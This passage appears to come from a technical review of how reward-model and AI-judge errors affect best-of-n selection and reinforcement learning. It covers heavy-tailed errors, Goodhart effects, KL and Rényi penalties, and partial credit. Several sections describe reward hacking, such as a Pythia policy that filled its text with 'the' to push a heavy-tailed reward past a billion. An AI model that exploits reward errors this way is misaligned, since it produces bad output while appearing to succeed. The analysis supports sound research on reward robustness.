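| Four great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Better examples gave better policies in every column. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which probably inflated the win rates, but the HealthBench scores improved similarly. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the first rubric or with one refined on a single pair peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained with a rubric refined on four varied pairs declined much later.

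Comparing the rubrics refined with one good pair and one great pair is the best test of the theory that accuracy at the top matters most, because both were refined the same number of times. The great-pair rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 more often on the stronger model's answers (45.8% against 42.2%) and slightly less often on the weaker model's (66.7% against 67.9%), and it produced the better policy. We would expect these results if the theory is right.

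The other comparisons fit this pattern less well. Using four great pairs instead of one improved agreement on both the stronger and the weaker model's answers, so the policy's gain could have come from either. Making the four pairs more varied slightly lowered agreement on the stronger model's answers and slightly raised it on the weaker model's. The policy still improved in every column, so accuracy on the better answers cannot be the only factor.

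## When rare large errors dominate the top scores

When a grader's errors are normally distributed, answers with higher scores are better on average, however high the scores go. This holds only because very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution. If they were more common, most of the highest scores would go to ordinary answers that the grader had badly overrated.

### Light and heavy tails

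An error distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise, the tail is called light. Formally, a tail is heavy if exp(ax) × P(error > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive a. The table compares three error distributions, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of error | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
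|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
| Above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 620 |
| Above 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4,800 |

The Laplace distribution has exactly exponential tails, so it is the borderline case and counts as light. The last column is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls roughly as 1/x³. Errors above 2 are about equally common in all three distributions. Errors above 10 effectively never happen with the normal curve, but with Student's t a sample of 5,000 answers will probably contain one. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates an even larger contrast, in which 10,000 draws from a normal curve spanned less than 10, while 10,000 from a heavy-tailed distribution included values around 400.

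### What a very high score says about quality

Suppose quality follows a standard normal curve, and the score is quality plus an independent error from one of these distributions. The average quality of answers with a given score is then as follows.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
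| 6 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

Quality keeps rising with the score when errors are normal, but levels off when they follow a Laplace distribution. With Student's t errors, quality peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average of all answers. Up to the peak, the grader with Student's t errors is slightly better than the one with normal errors, because most of its errors are smaller.

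An answer can score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, the first is about 70 billion times more likely, because one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. If errors follow a Student's t distribution, the second is about 18,000 times more likely, so a very high score usually comes from a single extreme error.

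*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the normal and Student's t results by considering all the answers that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The first result requires the error to be independent of quality and to have a sufficiently heavier tail. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and P(quality > t)/P(error > t) must shrink faster than 1/tᵖ for some p above 1. Under these conditions, the average quality of answers scoring above t falls back to the average of all answers as t grows.

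The proof uses the fact that a heavy tail falls off slowly. To score above 100, an answer of quality 0 needs an error above 100, and an answer of quality 2 needs one above 98. With Student's t errors, an error above 98 is only 6% more likely than one above 100. Nearly the same fraction of answers therefore passes the threshold at every ordinary level of quality, and the mix of qualities hardly changes. With normal errors, the better answer would be about 10⁸⁶ times more likely to pass. The rest of the proof shows that other kinds of answers are too rare to matter. Quality has too light a tail to reach the threshold by itself, and a moderately large quality plus a moderately large error is much less likely than one enormous error.

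The second result covers independent errors whose tail is light enough that P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows. If quality has a finite average and no upper limit, the average quality of answers scoring above t then rises without limit. For any quality level c, an answer worse than c needs an error above t − c to score above t, while one better than c + 1 can do so with an error one point smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare by comparison, so the share of answers worse than c among those scoring above t goes to zero, however high c is. Laplace errors do not meet the condition, because each extra point reduces their tail probability by the same factor.

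Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 answers, with errors whose standard deviation was half that of quality. Quality rose steadily when the errors were normal. With most of the heavy-tailed errors they tried, it rose until n reached about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. A heavy tail can therefore go unnoticed when n is small. *Whether or Where?* simulated Student's t errors with bounded quality. Quality declined within 512 answers when the errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall.

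### When optimizing a measure does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same kind of measure, the sum of a goal and an error, mostly assuming the two are independent. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure further becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the law is weak, and the average goal levels off. When the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then falls sharply and ends where it started.

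During the fall, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. This happens because, when errors follow a power law, an option that needs a larger error to pass the threshold tends to overshoot it by more. Worse options need larger errors, so they tend to score highest among the options that pass.

If the goal also follows a power law, whether the highest scores reflect quality or error depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the highest scores come from extreme quality, and the measure is an excellent guide at the top. Judging a grader's errors therefore requires knowing how quality is distributed too, because heavy-tailed errors may be harmless if the best answers are extraordinarily good.

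El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from their bounded case. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is about half the options for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. The rule is much too strict for other distributions. With errors 1/256 as variable as the goal, it gives a threshold of the top 0.4%, but in one of their examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

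### Why a KL penalty may not prevent this

A KL penalty is based on the logarithm of the change in each answer's probability, so it is too weak when the errors have a heavy tail.

Suppose the starting model's rewards follow the rescaled Student's t distribution, so about one answer in five billion has a reward above 1,000. A new policy produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Their average reward is about 1,500, so the policy's average reward rises from 0 to 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.17 from the starting model. If the policy instead produces answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, its average reward is again 15, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. With normally distributed rewards, an average of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

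Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's average quality is no higher than the starting model's in the limit, because nearly all of its answers are unchanged. This part of the argument does not require independence. The ideal policy from the previous section, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), does not exist when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the multiplied probabilities add up to infinity.

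The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might still improve quality. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on the sum of a reward model's score, which they treated as true quality, and a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training the text was still reasonable, but later it filled with "the" and the reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

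The problem disappears if the error has light tails and is independent of quality. A limit on KL divergence then limits how far the average reward can rise, and if quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets average quality rise without limit.

Another option is to penalize Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it rises sharply when a policy makes a very rare answer much more common. For the two policies above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13 and 20, so the policy that relies on rarer answers now gets the larger penalty. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed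 rewards and with attacks on the reward model, this penalty kept proxy and true rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

### Errors that depend on quality

The assumption most likely to fail is that a grader's errors are independent of answer quality. For instance, a grader may score poor answers more erratically than good ones, and then even normally distributed noise can fill the top scores with poor answers. Suppose half the answers have a quality of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a quality of −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. Good answers make up 76% of those scoring above 1, half of those scoring above 3, and only 2% of those scoring above 5.

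*Whether or Where?* proves the general version. If the noise is normal but its size depends on quality, and quality is bounded, then the quality of the highest-scoring answers approaches the level where the noise is greatest. If a grader is noisiest about middling work, as panels in most sports are, extreme scores would eventually go to middling work. If the noise is greatest for poor work, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In simulations of this case, the largest decline took quality below that of a random choice. Ranking accuracy can be high even when selection goes wrong, and it was 83% in one simulation where quality declined.

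A footnote in Kwa and colleagues describes a similar case. Quality is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every quality level. Yet nearly all very high scores go to answers in the middle group, because only those answers can be overrated. The footnote says their average quality approaches 0 as scores rise. It should approach 1, since the best answers in that group need the smallest errors to reach a given score. In both cases, average quality stops improving at very high scores.

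Equal noise at every level of quality does not guarantee that higher-scoring options are better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level, but have heavier tails for worse options. With these errors, the average quality of options at a given score falls without limit as the score rises. A study that reported only the bias and standard deviation of a grader's scores at each level of quality would miss this problem.

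Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that correlation between goal and error does little harm if the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the measure, whatever the correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, where low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, the goal instead falls to its minimum as the measure rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

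Dependence between errors and true quality may also explain why the gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed rewards, and light-tailed errors that were independent of true quality would not make the scores fall. They suggest that answers with large errors also tend to have features that lower their true quality.

### Scores with fixed limits

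An AI judge that scores from 0 to 100 cannot be off by more than 100 points, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail. Strictly speaking, a reward model's errors cannot have one either, because a model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

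Clipping rewards limits the damage from any one answer, but it doesn't make the highest scores accurate. If a developer clips all rewards at 5, an ordinary answer with an error of 50 gets the same score as an excellent answer that deserved its 5, and the grader saturates. Clipping also distorts the goal when real differences are huge. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its rewards were clipped.

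### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were fairly small even by 2024 standards, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's rewards for random text and Starling's for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random text had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were truly heavy-tailed because the evidence was ambiguous.

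They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.

Samples of this size reveal little about rarer outputs. If one answer in 100,000 received a reward of 1,000, a sample of 16,000 would contain none of them 85% of the time, while a training run that generated a million answers would produce about ten. The search covers some of this gap, but it could try only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The measurements are also of rewards rather than errors, and although light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, they don't show whether the errors depend on quality.

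Measurements on newer reward models are scarce and have the same limits. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 model, to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. A normal curve fitted the top 20% of rewards almost perfectly (r² of 0.996 and 0.999), and nine further cases looked similar. Hsu and colleagues estimated the tails for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they had rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score close to the maximum, which resembles saturation more than rare large errors.

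Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a classifier that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Standard estimates indicated heavy tails for text from all four language models tested. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and looked further into the tail, all four appeared light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input changed the estimated tail shape by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates would hold if the tail started at a different point.

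Measuring quality among the top-scoring answers avoids these difficulties, at least where someone can check the answers. *Whether or Where?* did this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, all involving programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, choosing the higher-scoring of two programs helped, but choosing the highest-scoring of 32 gave 5.9 percentage points fewer correct programs than choosing from two. With Starling-7B, selection reduced correctness from the start, with a drop of 16.5 points. Starling-7B is probably the model whose rewards for ordinary text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

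The spread of the scores in the tail did not help predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. The measured quality of the top answers predicted this very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, and the data could not show that either was better. Each prompt had only 32 answers, so the data also do not cover errors too rare to appear among them.

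## Errors about mediocre answers in reinforcement learning

The score of every answer a policy generates during reinforcement learning affects what it will generate next, so errors in scoring mediocre answers can determine how quickly the policy improves. These errors rarely matter in best-of-n, which uses scores only to pick the highest-scoring answer.

### How one update works

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most developers use policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in whatever direction raises its average reward fastest. In the simplest case there is one prompt, a fixed list of possible answers, and one adjustable number per answer, called its logit. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. One update changes the logit by

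η × p × (r − V),

where p is the answer's current probability, r is its reward, V is the policy's current average reward, and η is a small constant called the learning rate. An answer's logit rises only if its reward beats the average, and it rises faster if the answer is already common.

Suppose a policy can give an excellent, mediocre or poor answer. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

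| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | +0.005 | 5.02% |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | +0.040 | 52.00% |
| Poor | −1 | 45% | −0.045 | 42.98% |

The excellent answer has the highest reward, but the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as much because the policy gives that answer ten times as often. After the first few updates, the excellent answer becomes less likely even though its logit is still rising, because the mediocre answer's logit is rising faster and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

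Every reward in this example is correct, but after 50 updates the policy gives the mediocre answer 89% of the time and the excellent one 3%. By then the mediocre answer's reward is only slightly above the average of 0.67, so progress slows. The excellent answer's probability falls to about 1% after about 1,500 updates and takes more than 5,000 updates to reach 50%.

Best-of-n does not have this problem. With 64 answers from the original policy, a perfect grader would find the excellent answer 96% of the time.

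### When an error helps

Now suppose the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the poor one. The average reward drops to −0.9, and only the excellent answer scores above average. The excellent answer's probability rises from the first update and reaches 50% after about 85 updates.

This is the main idea of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments used the same rewards and learning rate but divided the poor answers into three. The excellent answer had a starting probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, and the lower that probability was, the longer the mediocre answer delayed training. This happened both with exact updates and with updates estimated from sampled answers.

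They also proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the excellent answer starts with probability p, training on the true rewards takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to get close to the best possible reward. Training with the mediocre answer underrated takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the ratio between these bounds grows slowly. Making the excellent answer a million times rarer only about triples it. The proof requires a policy that already gives the mediocre answer at least almost 90% of the time, although the experiments show stalling when the policy gives it 50% of the time.

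Underrating mediocre answers slows learning early in training. After 50 updates in the three-answer example, the policy trained with the error has an average true reward of 0.08, compared with 0.67 for the one trained on correct rewards. It takes about 100 updates to catch up. If the policy could never give the excellent answer, it would learn nothing, because the error would give the mediocre and poor answers the same reward.

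Underrating mediocre answers also can't help best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that no grader does better at best-of-n than one that ranks every answer correctly. If none of the n answers is excellent, a grader with this error may pick a poor answer over a mediocre one.

Whether the error helps also depends on how similar the answers are. Language models don't have a separate logit for each answer, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Shang and colleagues found that if making the mediocre answer more likely tends to make the excellent one less likely, the delay gets worse, and the policy may never reach the excellent answer. If the two are very similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be the only way to reach the excellent one. A clumsy but correct proof may be a useful step towards an elegant one, while a vague answer that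 avoids the question probably doesn't help the policy reach a better one.

### Errors that do little harm and errors that do a lot

A grading error usually does little harm if the wrong reward is still below the policy's average reward at the start of training. With exact updates that average never falls, so the answer stays below average and its own reward keeps lowering its probability. In the three-answer example, if a grader scored the poor answer −0.5 instead of −1, training would still make it rarer, only more slowly. The exceptions are excellent answers scored below average, which the policy may never learn to give, and bad answers that closely resemble highly rewarded ones.

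Errors about very unlikely answers also do little harm at first. Even when each update takes every possible answer into account, it multiplies each answer's advantage (r − V) by that answer's probability, so unlikely answers have little effect on the policy. Shang and colleagues proved that if the wrongly scored answers are rare enough at the start, the policy stays close to the one that correct rewards would produce.

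The proof requires these answers to be rare, and its limit on how common they can be shrinks exponentially with training time. The result therefore does not rule out the rare, hugely overrated answers described in the previous section. An unlikely answer with the highest reward gains probability very slowly, but it can still end up with most of the probability.

Two kinds of error remain clearly harmful. If a bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one, training can end with the policy giving the bad answer. If a common bad answer gets a mediocre reward, training can stall on it even though the grader ranks the excellent answer first. For example, if the common answer in the example really deserves −1 but the grader gives it 0.8, the policy follows the same path as before and gives a bad answer almost every time for thousands of updates.

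The theory covers a single prompt and a policy whose logits are linear functions of fixed features of each answer. It also assumes exact updates with a very small learning rate and no KL penalty. Because these are simplifications, Shang and colleagues tested the ideas on real language models.

### Accuracy measures that allow for harm

Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy test for reward models. Their version doesn't penalize a reward model for ordering two answers wrongly if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They estimated the average from ten of the policy's own answers, so the same reward model can get different accuracy scores with different policies.

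They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured how much the answers improved. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their published results, between each accuracy measure and the improvement.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 |
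| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure did better with the two Llama models and made little or no difference with the others. The two measures were almost identical for Qwen, because wrongly favoured answers rarely scored below the policy's average. With only 13 reward models, chance would typically move each correlation by about 0.3, so the evidence for the new measure is weak. Giving less weight to pairs of unlikely answers did not consistently help.

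Neither measure predicted the worst failure. One reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, ordered 83% of pairs correctly and improved OLMo more than any other did. But training Llama 3.2 1B with it lowered the true reward by 1.9, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's less than 1% of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was an unremarkable 85%.

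Public test scores did not predict the improvement from training any better. Of the 13 reward models, the one that scored highest on *RewardBench 2* produced the second-smallest improvement in Llama 3.2 3B, and the one with the lowest listed score produced the second-largest.

### Partial credit

If an answer meets only one of a task's two requirements, a developer can give it half the reward or none. Half credit seems fairer and gives the policy something to learn from before it can do the whole task. But if only fully correct answers are useful, half credit overrates partly correct ones, which may be common enough to stall training.

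Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. In one set, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with either 0.5 points for each instruction it followed or 1 point only if it followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When it initially followed both about equally often, either method tended to work. Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

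However, even in the setting where all-or-nothing rewards had the advantage, they worked in only about half of the runs. In the others, the model learned neither instruction, perhaps because fully correct answers were too rare at first. Each update used 16 prompts with 96 answers each. If one answer in 10,000 is fully correct, only about 14% of updates will include one, and in the rest every answer gets the same reward.

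Partial credit also succeeded in some cases where one instruction was much easier, including some where all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't predict whether partial credit will work. Shang and colleagues also cite a study in which the starting policy almost never gave a fully correct answer, and researchers got better results by starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards. A developer could therefore check how often the policy gives fully correct answers before removing partial credit.

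### Correct rankings with small differences

Training can also be slow when a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all similar scores. Every reward is then close to the average, so every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Reward variance measures how much the rewards differ across the policy's own answers to a prompt.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. It applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training.

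The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that orders nearly every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one very good answer a reward of 1 and gives all the others rewards near 0, in the wrong order. Its mistakes hardly matter because it ranks the very good answer far above the rest.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B with five ordinary reward models, with the true reward, and with an altered version of the true reward. The altered version divided the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but gave those prompts almost no effect on training. It improved the policy much more slowly than ordinary reward models did, although they ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

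For about the first pass through the training data, one of the ordinary models worked better than the true reward. In longer training, the true reward kept improving the policy after the gains from ordinary models had levelled off or started to reverse.

Halfway through the first pass, improvement in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's answers at −0.28. The deliberately weakened but perfectly accurate model partly explains the negative correlation. In three variations of the experiment, the correlation with reward variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. Each correlation is based on a handful of reward models.

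High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough for good training either. In another experiment, RM-Gemma-2B's scores for Pythia 1B's answers varied more than those of three other reward models, but were the least accurate. Training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest gain in the reward used for training and the smallest gain in the true reward.

Initial reward variance doesn't explain the stall in the three-answer example. It is 0.82 with correct rewards and only 0.19 when the grader underrates the mediocre answer, yet the policy trained with the underrating grader reaches the excellent answer much sooner. With correct rewards, the variance falls below 0.01 as the policy settles on the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues point out the same reversal in their theorem, so measuring variance only once, before training, can be misleading.

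### What compression does to training

A grader that compresses its scores by multiplying every gap by the same factor w doesn't change which answer wins best-of-n, but it multiplies every advantage by w and the reward variance by w². With w = 0.5, the policy in the three-answer example would follow the same path in twice as many updates.

With a KL penalty, compression also changes the final policy. The ideal policy from earlier multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy in the example gives the excellent answer 85% of the time, but this falls to 42% if the grader halves all its scores.

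A developer who knows about the compression can compensate by multiplying the rewards by 1/w. Common training software also compensates for part of it automatically by scaling each update by the typical size of recent ones. But a single multiplier can't fix a grader that compresses more on some prompts than on others, as the altered reward in the Pythia experiment did. Multiplying rewards also magnifies any noise in the updates. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards did not change their main results.

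Rescaling within each group of answers solves the problem more fully. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. If the true qualities are 5, 4 and 1, the rescaled rewards are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. A grader with w = 0.8 and m = 3 gives the same answers 4.6, 3.8 and 1.4, which rescale to the same numbers. This works even if w and m differ between prompts, as long as they are the same for all the answers to one prompt. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would leave the rewards compressed.

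Rescaling cannot separate answers with the same score. If all the answers to a prompt get a 5, every difference from the average is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. An AI judge that gives most of the competent answers the same score will therefore waste many training prompts.

Rescaling can also turn a trivial difference into a large one. The two equally correct film terms mentioned earlier received rewards that differed by only 0.25. In a group of two, rescaling turns those rewards into +1 and −1, the same values an excellent answer and a terrible one would get.

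The same magnification can also help a policy stop giving a mediocre answer. Suppose 63 of 64 answers are mediocre, with a reward of 0.8, and one is excellent, with a reward of 1. After rescaling, the excellent answer has a reward of 7.9, and it would be 7.9 even if the original gap were ten times larger. But a policy that gives the excellent answer 1% of the time produces it in only about half of its groups of 64.

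### Do only errors at the top matter?

Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model only needs to rank the best answers correctly. Their conclusion comes from analysing the ideal policy, which depends on the starting probabilities and the rewards but not on the training steps taken to reach it. Shang and colleagues study those steps, which matter because a developer who stops after a fixed number of updates may never get close to the ideal policy.

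The two results agree about the worst answers. Misordering the worst half of the answers does almost no harm to the ideal policy, and errors on answers scored below the policy's average usually do little harm during training. The results differ about answers that are better than the policy's average but far from the best. These may be most of a weak policy's good answers, so their scores largely determine what it learns first.

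As the policy improves, its average reward rises and more answers fall below it. In the three-answer example, the mediocre answer starts 0.8 points above the average. Once the policy gives the excellent answer most of the time, the mediocre answer is below average, and even underrating it by a lot makes little difference. By then, the scores that matter are those of the best answers and any bad answers that score as high. A grader therefore must be accurate higher up the scale as training continues, and testing it on the starting policy's answers can miss the errors that matter later.
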